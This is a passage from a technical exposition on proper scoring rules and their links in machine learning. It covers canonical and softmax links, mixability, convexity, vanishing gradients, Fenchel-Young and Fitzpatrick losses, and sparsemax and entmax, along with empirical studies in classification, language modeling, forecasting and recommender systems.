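Under the Brier score, the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has a penalty of 0.38, 0.78 or 0.98, depending on which class occurs. The canonical link represents this forecast by the raw scores (0.6, 0.2), and the softmax link represents it by (0.916, 0.405), but the penalties are the same. Since this holds for every forecast, both links give the same set of penalty lists. The Bayes risk at p is the lowest p-weighted average penalty among those lists, so it doesn't depend on the link. The generator and the excess loss D(p, q) don't either, because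 they are derived from the Bayes risk.

The link also has no effect on mixability, which matters when a learner combines the forecasts of several experts. In each round the learner sees the experts' forecasts and makes its own, and then the learner and the experts each incur a loss. Vladimir Vovk showed in 1995 that if the loss is η-mixable, the learner can keep its total loss within (log N)/η of the total loss of the best of N experts, however many rounds there are. With ten experts and η = 1, the gap is at most 2.3.

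A value of η passes the test if the set of penalty lists, together with all worse lists, is convex after every penalty x is replaced with exp(−ηx). For the log loss with η = 1, the penalty −log qᵢ becomes qᵢ, so the set consists of the simplex and the points below it, which is convex. The largest η that passes gives the best guarantee, although Williamson and colleagues write "smallest".

Tim van Erven and colleagues relate η to the curvature of the Bayes risk. With two classes, η is the smallest value, over all thresholds, of the log loss's weight divided by the weight of the loss in question. The Brier score has a weight of 4 everywhere and the log loss has a weight of at least 4, so η = 1 for both. For the boosting loss, the ratio falls to zero near 0 and 1, so the loss is not mixable under any link.

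### Finding the proper loss inside a loss on scores

Many losses start as formulas in raw scores that don't mention probabilities. Williamson and colleagues proved that a continuous loss of this kind has a proper composite form if and only if each list of penalties it can produce is the best choice for exactly one probability vector p. The link pairs that p with the scores that produce the list. The proper loss is strictly proper if every p also has only one best list.

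The proper loss in a composite form is essentially unique. If two pairs of proper loss and link give the same loss on scores, both proper losses have the same Bayes risk, which is the lowest expected loss over all scores, so they agree almost everywhere. If the loss on scores is continuous, they agree everywhere. If, in addition, different scores always produce different penalties, the link is unique, because for each p only one score vector gives the penalties that the proper loss assigns at p.

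The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, has no proper composite form. With two classes and one score v, it is max(0, 1 − v) when class 1 occurs and max(0, 1 + v) when class 2 occurs. A smooth version replaces max(0, 1 − v) with T log(1 + exp((1 − v)/T)) for some T > 0, and does the same for class 2. Williamson and colleagues show that the smooth version has a proper composite form for every T. With T = 0.1, the forecast for class 1 rises from 0.50 at v = 0.5 to 0.99 at v = 1.5. As T shrinks, this rise happens over a narrower range of scores around v = 1. In the limit, v = 1 is the best score for every probability strictly between one half and 1, so the probability cannot be recovered from the score.

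Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer's multiclass hinge loss, from 2001, loses even more information about the probabilities. When class i occurs, the penalty is the larger of 0 and 1 + m − vᵢ, where m is the highest score among the other classes. If all the scores are equal, the penalty is 1 whichever class occurs. If the top score leads the next one by d, the penalty is at least 1 − d when the top-scoring class occurs and at least 1 + d otherwise. The expected loss is then at least 1 + d(1 − 2t), where t is the probability of the top-scoring class. This is at least 1 when t is at most one half, so equal scores minimize the expected loss whenever no class has probability above one half.

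Equal scores are therefore best for (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), for (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and for every other distribution in which no class has a majority. The same list of penalties is optimal for all these distributions, so the loss has no proper composite form. A user can't even tell from equal scores which class is most likely. If some class has a probability t above one half, the lowest expected loss is 2(1 − t). The Bayes risk is thus twice that of a user who can either name a class or abstain with a loss of 0.5.

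### Why the canonical link makes every proper loss convex

Training is easier if the loss is convex in the scores, because every local minimum of a convex function is a global one. With two classes, let q be the forecast for class 1, and let y be 1 if class 1 occurs and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is

w(q) q′(v) (q − y),

where w is the weight function and q′(v) is the rate at which the forecast changes with the score. The second derivative is

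w(q) q′(v)² + (q − y) × (the rate at which w(q) q′(v) changes with v).

The first term is never negative. The factor q − y in the second term is positive for one outcome and negative for the other, so if w(q) q′(v) changes quickly enough, the loss curves downwards for one outcome. The canonical link has slope w(q), so q′(v) = 1/w(q). The product w(q) q′(v) is then always 1, so the second term is zero.

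Williamson and colleagues showed that the same cancellation occurs with K classes, so the Hessian of the loss in the scores is the inverse of H(q). Since G is convex, neither H(q) nor its inverse has negative eigenvalues. Every proper loss with a smooth generator and an invertible H(q) is therefore convex in the scores under its canonical link.

Other links can also give convex losses. For two classes, Reid and Williamson proved that a strictly proper loss with weight w and link ψ is convex in the scores exactly when

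−1/q ≤ w′(q)/w(q) − ψ″(q)/ψ′(q) ≤ 1/(1 − q)

for every q between 0 and 1. With the canonical link, the middle expression is 0, so the condition always holds. For the Brier score with softmax, the middle expression is 1/q − 1/(1 − q), and the inequalities hold only when q is between 1/3 and 2/3. Outside that range, the loss curves downwards for one of the outcomes.

For a single input, the Brier score with softmax still has no false minimum, because the derivative of the expected loss changes sign only at the true probability. But gradient descent can fail when the loss is summed over several cases. Suppose a two-class model has one weight a and score v = ax, and is trained on one case with x = 10 in class 2 and another with x = 1 in class 1. The total Brier loss is lowest, at 0.63, when a is about −0.2. If training starts at a = 1, however, gradient descent keeps increasing a, and the total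 loss approaches 2. With the log loss, gradient descent from the same start moves a to the only minimum, near −0.28.

Reid and Williamson also found that if a loss puts vanishing weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, as a close approximation to the 0-1 loss must, no invertible link whose range is the whole real line can make it convex.

### Confidently wrong forecasts and vanishing gradients

With three classes, the scores (10, 0, 0) give a softmax forecast of 0.9999 for class 1 and 0.00005 for each of the others. If class 3 occurs, the Brier penalty is almost 2, its maximum. The log loss gradient is the forecast minus the outcome, about (1, 0, −1). The Brier gradient with softmax is about (0.00027, −0.00009, −0.00018), which is thousands of times smaller.

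The gradient is small because the chain rule multiplies the Brier score's gradient with respect to the probabilities by the slope of softmax, which is close to zero at extreme scores. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes down the score of class 1 when the scores are (s, 0, 0) and class 3 occurs.

| s | Forecast for class 1 | Log loss with softmax | Brier score with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
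| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.787 | 0.396 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.0003 |

With softmax, the Brier score therefore corrects a moderately wrong forecast faster than a badly wrong one. This slows learning when a model starts out confidently wrong, but it can help when the label is wrong, because the mislabeled example then has little effect on training. The Brier score's canonical link avoids the vanishing gradient, because the gradient is again the forecast minus the outcome. Under that link, however, scores as extreme as (10, 0, 0) match no probability vector, so the loss must be extended to cover them.

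### Strong convexity and the cost of a reference class

A loss is strongly convex with constant c > 0 if its second derivative is at least c in every direction. Williamson and colleagues show that a canonical loss meets this condition exactly when the curvature of its generator G is at most 1/c. The log loss is not strongly convex because the curvature of its generator grows without limit near the boundary of the simplex.

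For the Brier score in reduced coordinates, H(q) = 2(I + 11ᵀ), where I is the identity and 11ᵀ is the all-ones matrix. Its eigenvalue is 2K in the direction (1, …, 1) and 2 in every perpendicular direction. The second derivatives of the canonical loss therefore lie between 1/(2K) and 1/2, so the loss is strongly convex with c = 1/(2K).

The condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, affects how fast gradient descent converges. Reid and colleagues and Williamson and colleagues both state that squared error is the only canonical loss that can have a condition number of 1, because the second derivatives of its Bayes risk form minus the identity matrix. This is wrong for three or more classes in the reduced coordinates that both papers use, where squared error has condition number K. The generator whose matrix is the identity in these coordinates is half the sum of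 the first K−1 squared probabilities, and its loss leaves out the squared error for the reference class.

The remark is right in symmetric coordinates, with one score per class and the scores summing to zero. The curvature of the Brier generator is then 2 in every direction, so the condition number is 1. Gradient descent on the expected loss under the true probabilities, with a step size of 2, reaches those probabilities in one step. In reduced coordinates, with the same step size, each step multiplies the error in the reference class's probability by 1 − 1/K, so with a thousand classes it takes nearly 700 steps to halve that error. Choosing a reference class slows this method down but doesn't change the loss of any forecast.

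### Models that can't choose each forecast freely

Training can't set q independently for every input. Williamson and colleagues note in a footnote that, in this case, the link can affect the lowest loss a family of models can reach.

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 at three equally common inputs, x = 0, 1 and 2, and the model's score is v = a + bx. The log-odds of rain are 0, log 3 and 2 log 3, which are linear in x, so the model can match the probabilities exactly with the softmax link. With the canonical link of the Brier score, the forecast itself must be linear in x. The best linear forecasts are about 0.52, 0.72 and 0.92, with an average excess Brier loss of 0.0011. If the chances of rain are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 instead, the linear forecast is exact and the model can't match the probabilities exactly with the softmax link. The best link therefore depends on the data, even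 when the proper loss stays the same.

Reid and colleagues tested the effect of the link in a boosting experiment. They kept the log loss fixed and varied the inverse link, using two basic ones and three weighted averages of them. The data came from three overlapping clusters, with 4,800 points for training and 1,200 for testing. All five losses had the same Bayes risk, but test accuracy over the rounds of boosting depended on the link. The experiment covered only one synthetic problem. In 2016, Williamson and colleagues still considered it an open question how knowledge of the model family should guide the choice of loss.

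A loss that is convex in the scores can still be hard to minimize over a model's weights. In a linear model, the scores are linear in the weights, so the loss is convex in the weights too. This fails for a deep network, which multiplies weights from different layers. For example, if a two-class model has score v = ab and class 1 occurs, the log loss is log(1 + exp(−ab)). The loss is 0.018 at (a, b) = (2, 2) and (−2, −2) but 0.693 at their midpoint, (0, 0), so it is not convex in the weights. The canonical link helps only with the last layer, since fitting that layer is a convex problem if the earlier layers are fixed.

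### Changing the loss in a classifier

Sarkar (2026), in *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, compared the log loss with several alternatives on small neural networks with two hidden layers. One alternative was a Brier score with extra weight on some classes and pairs of classes. Another added smooth ridges to the quadratic generator to concentrate curvature in chosen regions of the simplex. The data were images of handwritten digits, breast cancer records and two synthetic problems, and each result was an average over five random seeds.

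The choice of proper loss made little difference on clean data. For the digits, accuracy was 0.963 with the log loss and 0.967 with both alternatives. Sarkar then replaced 40% of the digits' training labels with random wrong ones and kept the test labels clean.

| Training loss | Proper? | Accuracy | Log loss on test data | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Yes | 0.915 | 0.762 | 0.391 |
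| Weighted Brier score | Yes | 0.921 | 0.684 | 0.350 |
| Quadratic with ridges | Yes | 0.920 | 0.695 | 0.360 |
| Absolute loss | No | 0.926 | 0.266 | 0.028 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | No | 0.934 | 0.244 | 0.027 |

Generalised cross-entropy is a compromise between the log loss and the absolute loss. Both improper losses beat the proper ones by a wide margin on every measure except accuracy, where the gap was small. An image that is clearly a 7 has a training label of 7 with probability 0.6, so a proper loss is lowest on average when the forecast for 7 is 0.6. On the clean test labels that forecast should be close to 1, which explains most of the calibration error of about 0.4. The absolute loss is lowest on average when all the probability is on the most likely class, and here that class was usually right.

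A second test had 30 times as many training cases in the most common class as in the rarest, but a balanced test set. Average accuracy over the ten classes was about 0.16 for all the proper losses in the table and 0.63 for Balanced Softmax, which adds the log of each class's training count to that class's score during training but not at test time. This method keeps the log loss and uses the link to correct for the change in class frequencies between training and testing.

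Five seeds are too few for firm conclusions. Sarkar notes that the study's significance test could not have given a p-value below 0.0625, however consistent the results. The losses also shared one learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. Because the forecasts came from softmax, replacing the log loss changed both the statistical weighting and the shape of the optimisation problem. The comparison therefore can't show which change caused any difference.

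### Training language models with other proper losses

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and are usually trained with the log loss. The log loss of a whole text is the sum of the log losses of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Computing the Brier score of a whole text would require the probability of every possible text, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰ texts of just 20 tokens.

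Shao, Meng and colleagues avoided this in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) by applying the Brier and spherical losses to each token separately. The expected total loss is lowest only if every conditional forecast is right, which makes the probability of every text right too. They fine-tuned two language models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 52,000 instruction-following examples, and trained smaller translation and summarisation models from scratch. Changing only the loss substantially improved the generated text.

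Shao and colleagues also found that bounded losses barely penalize a model for ignoring slightly blurred labels, which developers often use to prevent overconfidence. Suppose there are 100 possible tokens and the blurred target gives the correct one a probability of 0.901 and each of the others 0.001. A model that forecasts the correct token with certainty has an infinite expected log loss, but its excess Brier loss is only 0.0099 and its excess spherical loss is about 0.0001. Shao and colleagues therefore added a logarithmic penalty for tokens whose forecast probability falls below the blurred target's minimum. The combined loss is still strictly proper for that target.

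Other researchers have since extended the approach. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) uses a training objective that works with any strictly proper loss, including the Brier score. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) trains a model to predict continuous quantities whose likelihood is intractable, so it uses a strictly proper loss that doesn't need the likelihood. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) uses a squared loss on token probabilities to train a model that generates text through continuous vectors.

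Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, isolated the effect of the proper loss more cleanly. They trained five versions of the language model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast yes-or-no news events, such as whether a politician would win an election. Each version used a different strictly proper loss but the same 7,076 training questions and settings. The model wrote its probability as text, so no link mapped raw scores to the forecast. For each question it produced eight answers, and training reinforced those that scored better than the average of the eight.

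Two of the losses came from the family that Buja and colleagues designed, which weights threshold c in proportion to c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1). Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) near one half. The table gives results on 965 new questions. The squared error is (q − y)², half the two-class Brier score.

| Training loss | Log loss | Squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
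| Log | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 |
| No further training | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 |

The model trained on the log loss had the best log loss, and the one trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, but the differences between them were small. Beta(8,8) did clearly worse. Only 27% of the training events happened, so many of the right forecasts were probably low. Beta(8,8) puts less than a thousandth as much weight at 0.1 as at 0.5, so training does almost nothing to separate forecasts of 0.05 from forecasts of 0.15. Each version in the table was trained only once. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier versions with three seeds, the small differences in overall performance varied with the seed, but the Brier version's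 forecasts consistently carried more information about the outcomes and the log version's consistently had less random noise.

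## Raw scores that match no probability vector

The canonical link maps every forecast to raw scores, but using a model requires the reverse map, from any scores the model produces to a forecast. For some proper losses, many score vectors correspond to no forecast. Under the Brier score, for example, no forecast for sun, cloud and rain has the raw scores (2, 1.2, 0).

### The range of the canonical link

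Under the log loss, every pair of scores corresponds to exactly one forecast. Under the Brier score, the reachable pairs (2(q₁ − q₃), 2(q₂ − q₃)) fill only the triangle with vertices (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, −2), which are the scores of the three certain forecasts. The point (2, 1.2) lies outside this triangle, beyond the edge where rain has probability zero. Applying the inverse link formula to it gives (0.8, 0.4, −0.2), which sums to 1 but is not a forecast because its last entry is negative.

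Linear models easily produce scores outside the range. In the earlier example with rain at x = 0, 1 and 2, the best linear forecasts were about 0.52, 0.72 and 0.92, so the same line gives 1.12 at x = 3. When the inputs are unbounded, a linear model stays within the range only if all its weights are zero.

This happens because each score is the difference between two penalties, so bounded penalties give bounded scores. The range covers every score vector only if G is steep, meaning its slope becomes infinite at every point on the edge of the simplex, and then some penalty grows without limit there. So no loss can have both a finite penalty for every forecast and a canonical link that reaches every score.

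### Extending the inverse link

The conjugate G*(v), defined as the maximum of v·p − G(p) over forecasts p, exists for every score vector v. If G is strictly convex, exactly one forecast attains this maximum. That forecast is the one the inverse link gives when v is in the link's range, and otherwise it lies on the boundary of the simplex.

For the Brier score, completing the square gives

v·p − G(p) = 1 + ‖v‖²/4 − ‖p − v/2‖².

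The maximiser is therefore the point of the simplex closest to v/2, its Euclidean projection. André Martins and Ramón Astudillo introduced this map for classifiers in 2016 under the name sparsemax, because it can give some classes a probability of exactly zero. It subtracts a threshold τ from every halved score and replaces negative results with zero:

qᵢ = max(0, vᵢ/2 − τ).

We find τ by sorting the halved scores from largest to smallest, here 1, 0.6 and 0, and adding classes one at a time. With m classes, τ is the sum of their halved scores minus 1, divided by m. For sun alone, τ = 0, and for sun and cloud, τ = (1.6 − 1)/2 = 0.3. Adding rain would give τ = 0.2, which is above rain's halved score of 0, so rain gets probability 0. The forecast is (0.7, 0.3, 0), whereas softmax turns the raw scores into (0.631, 0.284, 0.085).

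Most papers define sparsemax with the generator ½‖p‖², which is half the Brier generator up to a constant, so their version projects v itself and gives (0.9, 0.1, 0) here. A model can make up for the difference by scaling its scores.

### Fenchel-Young losses

Blondel and colleagues build a loss directly from G and G*. If the vector y marks the class that occurred, with a 1 in its position and 0 elsewhere, the Fenchel-Young loss of the scores v is

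L(v, y) = G*(v) + G(y) − v·y.

The penalty is the gap in the Fenchel-Young inequality, so it is never negative. When G is 0 at the corners, as for the Brier score, the penalty when class i occurs is G*(v) − vᵢ. This is the canonical loss formula, now applied to every score vector. The loss is convex in the scores, and its gradient is still the forecast minus the outcome.

For v = (2, 1.2, 0), the conjugate is 2 × 0.7 + 1.2 × 0.3 + 0.42 = 2.18. The table compares the Fenchel-Young loss with the Brier score of the forecast (0.7, 0.3, 0).

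| | Sun occurs | Cloud occurs | Rain occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenchel-Young loss | 0.18 | 0.98 | 2.18 |
| Brier score | 0.18 | 0.98 | 1.58 |

The two differ only for the class that the forecast excluded. To see why, let g(q) be the gradient of G at the forecast q. Subtracting the proper loss, −G(q) − g(q)·(eᵢ − q), from G*(v) − vᵢ leaves (g(q) − v)·(eᵢ − q). Because q is the maximiser, moving probability between classes can't increase v·q − G(q). The difference vⱼ − gⱼ(q) must therefore have the same value λ for every class with positive probability, and it can't exceed λ for a class with probability zero. What remains of the gap between the losses is

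λ − (vᵢ − gᵢ(q)),

which is zero if class i has positive probability. In the example, λ = 0.6. Rain's score would have to rise above 0.6 before rain received any probability, and the extra penalty of 0.6 is the amount by which it falls short.

The Fenchel-Young loss therefore equals the proper composite loss for every outcome exactly when the scores are the gradient of G at the forecast, up to a constant added to all of them. If G is steep, all scores have this form, so the two losses always agree, as they do for the log loss with softmax. When the scores don't have this form, the Fenchel-Young loss is an upper bound on the composite loss.

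The bound is useful in training. *Learning Classifiers with Fenchel-Young Losses* (Blondel, Martins and Niculae, 2019) points out that the bound is always convex in the scores, but the squared error of a sparsemax forecast need not be. Suppose rain occurs, and its score t varies while the score for sun stays at 2 and the score for cloud at 1.2. The Brier score is 1.58 for every t up to 0.6 and then starts to fall, so it is not convex. At t = 0 its gradient is (0.2, −0.2, 0), so a training step would move the scores for sun and cloud closer together without changing the score for rain. The gradient of the Fenchel-Young loss is (0.7, 0.3, −1), so a training step would raise the score for rain.

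However, the training loss is no longer bounded. For the scores (10, 0, 0), sparsemax gives sun a probability of 1. If it rains, the Brier score is 2, its maximum, but the Fenchel-Young loss is 10 and grows with the score for sun. A mislabelled case can therefore have a large effect on training, as it can under the log loss.

### What invertibility buys

A softmax forecast determines the scores up to an additive constant, because vᵢ − vⱼ = log(qᵢ/qⱼ). Sparsemax loses some of this information when it gives a class zero probability. The scores (2, 1.2, 0.6), (2, 1.2, 0) and (2, 1.2, −50) all give the forecast (0.7, 0.3, 0), and any scores where sun leads both other classes by at least 2 give (1, 0, 0).

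The Fenchel-Young loss still gives different penalties to raw scores that lead to the same forecast. If it rains, the three vectors that lead to (0.7, 0.3, 0) have penalties of 1.58, 2.18 and 52.18. Readers can't compute these penalties from the published forecasts alone, so a fair comparison between models should use the Brier score of the forecasts. The differing penalties also show that the Fenchel-Young loss is not a proper loss applied to a forecast, because a proper loss gives each forecast one list of penalties. Each list here is the best choice for only one p, and so meets the test that Williamson and colleagues gave for a proper composite form. But several lists share the same p on the edge of the simplex, so the test is reliable only for forecasts in the interior.

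Even without an invertible link, minimising the expected loss still leads to the true probabilities p if G is strictly convex. As with the canonical loss, the expected loss under p exceeds the Bayes risk by the gap in the Fenchel-Young inequality, and strict convexity makes this gap zero exactly when the forecast from v is p. If G is instead 0 on the whole simplex, the construction gives the perceptron loss, which is the highest score minus the score of the class that occurred. Equal scores minimise its expected value whatever p is, so it can't be used to estimate probabilities.

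Losing invertibility also has an advantage. If sun is certain, no finite scores minimise the log loss, so training keeps raising the score for sun. The Fenchel-Young loss for the Brier score reaches zero once the score for sun exceeds every other score by 2. Blondel and colleagues call this lead a separation margin, the property that support vector machines are known for, and state that no loss with a margin has a proper composite form. With two classes and one score v, the conjugate is 0 below −2, (v + 2)²/8 between −2 and 2, and v above 2. This gives the modified Huber loss, which is quadratic for moderate errors and linear for large ones.

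### Between softmax and sparsemax

The Tsallis generators connect the two maps. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, named the resulting family of maps entmax. With the scaling used for the Tsallis losses above, the forecast is

qᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)(vᵢ − λ)/α)^(1/(α−1)),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. At α = 2 this is sparsemax of the halved scores, and as α falls to 1 it approaches softmax. The table gives the forecasts for v = (2, 1.2, 0) and the lead that the top class needs for a forecast of 1.

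| α | Loss | Forecast | Lead needed for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log | (0.631, 0.284, 0.085) | none is enough |
| 1.5 | Tsallis | (0.671, 0.305, 0.023) | 3 |
| 2 | Brier | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 2 |

Every α above 1 can produce probabilities of exactly zero, but the score must be lower when α is smaller. With α = 1.5, the score for rain would have to fall to about −0.48 before the forecast gave it zero probability.

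For most values of α, a computer has to search for λ by repeatedly halving an interval. When α = 1.5, the square root of each positive probability is (vᵢ − λ)/3, so λ solves a quadratic equation. Peters and colleagues used this to derive an exact algorithm. In their German-to-English translation experiments, a model processed about 14,500 words a second with softmax, 13,000 with the exact algorithm and 10,500 with interval halving.

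### Several losses for one link

A link doesn't determine its loss. Rakotomandimby, De Lara and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Fitzpatrick Losses*, construct a second convex loss for each generator, using a function that Simon Fitzpatrick introduced in 1988 to study monotone operators. The Fitzpatrick loss is

the largest value of (q − y)·(v − g(q)) over all forecasts q,

where g(q) is a gradient or subgradient of G. It is zero exactly when the forecast from v equals y, as the Fenchel-Young loss is, and otherwise it is never larger than the Fenchel-Young loss.

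For the Brier generator, the maximising q is the projection of the midpoint of v/2 and y. The loss is half the Brier score for scores within the range of the link, and a different function outside it. For v = (2, 1.2, 0), the penalties are 0.09, 0.49 and 1.12, whereas the Fenchel-Young penalties are 0.18, 0.98 and 2.18.

Sharing a link in this sense is weaker than being proper, because y can also be a list of proportions, such as the shares of several labels on one document. If y is always a single class, the average Fitzpatrick loss over outcomes differs from the loss at the average outcome by an amount that can depend on v. The true probabilities still minimise the expected loss for the Brier generator, but not for the log-loss generator. With two classes, if the softmax forecast has log-odds x in favour of the class that occurred, the log-loss generator gives a penalty of W(exp(−x − 1)),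 where W is the inverse of the function w·exp(w). When the true probability is 0.8, the expected penalty is lowest at a forecast of about 0.76. Reading the softmax output as a probability after training on single labels with this loss is therefore the same kind of mistake as with the focal loss.

Rakotomandimby and colleagues tested linear models on 11 datasets in which the targets were label proportions. The mean squared errors of models trained with Fitzpatrick losses and with their Fenchel-Young counterparts never differed by more than 0.024. The researchers recommend keeping the ordinary log loss with softmax, because its Fitzpatrick version requires solving an extra equation for each case. But they consider the Fitzpatrick version of the sparsemax loss a serious alternative to the original.

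### Forecasts of exactly zero

Exact zeros can be useful when there are many classes and few of them are plausible. Peters and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks to inflect words and to translate. Their German-to-English model with α = 1.5 gave positive probability to an average of about 16 of 17,993 possible next words, so a person could read the whole list. In the inflection task, one model gave positive probability to only three spellings for the past participle of "draw", including "drawn" and "drawed".

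Zeros also help with search. A program that generates text usually keeps only a few of the most probable partial sequences, so it can't be sure of finding the most probable complete sequence. If it keeps every sequence with positive probability, it is certain to find the most probable one. In the inflection task, with about 10,000 training examples per language, this happened for 87% of the validation words, and for 81% the model put all its probability on one spelling.

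Accuracy also improved, with α = 1.5 giving the best BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, in all six directions. From Romanian to English it scored 30.15, against 29.12 for softmax and 29.20 for sparsemax. These models used the same α for the output and for attention, the mechanism that weights the source words. When Peters and colleagues varied the two separately on German-to-English, the α for attention made little difference, and the best α for the output was about 1.33.

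The drawback is that forecasting zero for an outcome that can occur can be penalized heavily, depending on the loss. If the true probabilities are (0.68, 0.29, 0.03), forecasting (0.7, 0.3, 0) adds only 0.0014 to the expected Brier score but makes the expected log loss infinite. In language modeling, longer texts are more likely to be affected, because excluding one word gives the whole text probability zero. If a model excludes the actual next word once in a thousand words, a text of 1,000 words has about a 63% chance of containing such a word.

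Later evidence also can't correct a forecast of zero. Suppose the organiser of the garden party sees dark clouds, which are ten times as likely before rain as otherwise. By Bayes' rule, a forecast of 0.085 for rain rises to about 0.48, but a forecast of zero stays at zero. Since the best forecast under the Fenchel-Young loss is p itself, a zero is right only if the class is impossible. Other zeros come from too little data or from a model that can't represent p. They are acceptable when someone wants a short list of candidates, but not when a rare outcome would do great harm.

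### Sparse losses in recommender systems

Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Is Softmax Loss all you need?*, compared softmax with sparse alternatives in theory and in recommender systems. They proved that with the sparse losses, the scores that minimise the expected loss still give the k most likely classes the highest scores, for every k. But sparsemax and entmax preserve the order of the scores only weakly, because two classes with different scores can both get probability zero.

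Slower training with sparse losses has been attributed to two properties. First, the largest second derivative of the loss in the scores is at most 1/2 for softmax but reaches 1 for sparsemax, which calls for smaller training steps. This difference is partly due to scaling, since the maximum is also 1/2 with the Brier generator, which halves the scores. Second, if a class has probability zero and does not occur, the gradient for its score is exactly zero, so the case provides no information about that class. Rescaling the scores does not change this.

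In the experiments, models predicted which items a user would choose. The table gives the best NDCG@20 over three learning rates, a score that is higher when the right items are near the top of a list of 20. Matrix factorisation scores an item by taking the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. SASRec applies attention to the user's history, and LightGCN passes information along a graph of users and items. MovieLens contains film ratings, and Gowalla contains records of places people visited.

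| Model and data | Softmax | Entmax, α = 1.5 | Sparsemax | Rankmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, MovieLens | 0.2661 | 0.2643 | 0.2536 | 0.2851 |
| Matrix factorisation, Gowalla | 0.0953 | 0.0759 | 0.0992 | 0.1031 |
| SASRec, MovieLens | 0.1647 | 0.0972 | 0.1490 | 0.1789 |
| SASRec, Gowalla | 0.0470 | 0.0154 | 0.0351 | 0.0474 |
| LightGCN, MovieLens | 0.2279 | 0.1212 | 0.1695 | 0.1212 |

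Rankmax excludes every item whose score is more than 1 below the score of the item the user chose. Its probabilities depend on that choice, so they can be used in training but not as forecasts.

Pu and colleagues conclude that sparse losses can compete in simple models but lose too much information in more expressive ones, and they recommend softmax as the default when the number of classes is moderate. The rankings support this recommendation better than they support the explanation. Entmax with α = 1.5 lies between softmax and sparsemax in theory, yet it did worse than both in every SASRec and LightGCN comparison, so information lost through zeros can't be the only cause of the poor results. Training was also sensitive to the learning rate. With SASRec on MovieLens, lowering the rate from 0.0005 to 0.0001 reduced the sparsemax result from 0.1490 to 0.0229 but barely changed the softmax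 result.

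## Which mappings are canonical links, and how one is learned from data

So far we have started from a proper loss and derived its link. A model builder often starts instead with a map from scores to probabilities that suits the data, and wants to know whether it is the inverse canonical link of some proper loss. If it is, that loss is convex in the scores, and its gradient is the forecast minus the outcome. Whether such a loss exists depends on the number of classes.

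### Two classes: any smooth increasing map

Let h be a smooth map from a single score to the probability of class 1, with a positive slope everywhere and values that run from 0 to 1. Every such h is the inverse canonical link of a strictly proper loss. Let G*(v) be the area under h from a fixed starting point up to v. G* is convex because its slope, h, increases. Its conjugate is a strictly convex generator G, and the inverse canonical link of G is the gradient of G*, which is h. Changing the starting point only adds a constant to both penalties.

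For example, let h(v) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. The area under h to the left of v is v·h(v) plus the height of the bell curve at v. A forecast of 0.8 has a score of 0.842 and a penalty of 0.112 if class 1 occurs and 0.953 if it doesn't. The Bayes risk is the height of the bell curve at the score, here 0.280. Probit regression uses the same link but usually pairs it with the log loss, so its loss is composite but not canonical.

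### Three classes: two routes to the same scores

With three classes, a map from scores to probabilities can be smooth and invertible, and raise each class's probability when that class's score rises, without being the inverse canonical link of any proper loss. Suppose we double the score for sun before applying softmax, so that the probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃ of sun, cloud and rain are proportional to exp(2v₁), exp(v₂) and 1. If this map were an inverse canonical link, it would be the gradient of some function G*, so G* would have slope q₁ in v₁ and q₂ in v₂.

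We can calculate from these slopes how much G* rises between the scores (0, 0) and (1, 1). If we raise the score for sun first, G* rises by 0.57, and then by 0.17 when we raise the score for cloud, for a total of 0.74. If we raise the score for cloud first, the two rises are 0.45 and 0.43, for a total of 0.88. No function can rise by two different amounts between the same two points, so G* does not exist. With ordinary softmax, the total is 0.76 in either order.

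The routes agree around every small square exactly when the score for sun affects the probability of cloud at the same rate as the score for cloud affects the probability of sun. To check this, we write the rates in a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which qᵢ changes with vⱼ. At the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the map that doubles the score for sun has the following rates.

| | Score for sun | Score for cloud |
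|---|---|---|
| Probability of sun | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| Probability of cloud | −0.30 | 0.21 |

The matrix is not symmetric, since −0.30 differs from −0.15. Ordinary softmax has −0.15 in both places.

A smooth map defined for all lists of K−1 scores is the gradient of some function exactly when its derivative matrix M is symmetric everywhere. If M is also positive definite everywhere, meaning that x·Mx is positive for every non-zero vector x, the function is strictly convex. Symmetry alone does not guarantee convexity. For example, reversing the sign of every score before softmax keeps M symmetric but makes it negative definite, so raising a class's score lowers its probability.

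With K classes, symmetry requires (K−1)(K−2)/2 pairs of rates to be equal at every list of scores. That is no pairs for two classes, one for three, 36 for ten and almost half a million for a thousand. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number or adding a constant to each score before softmax keeps the matrix of rates symmetric. Multiplying the scores by a matrix A keeps it symmetric everywhere only if A is a multiple of the identity.

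### Learning the link with two classes

With two classes, any smooth increasing map can be a canonical link, so a learning algorithm can fit the map to the data along with the rest of the model. The usual starting point is the single index model, in which the probability of class 1 is u(w·x), where x is the input, w is a list of weights and u is an unknown increasing function. Logistic regression is the special case in which u is the two-class softmax.

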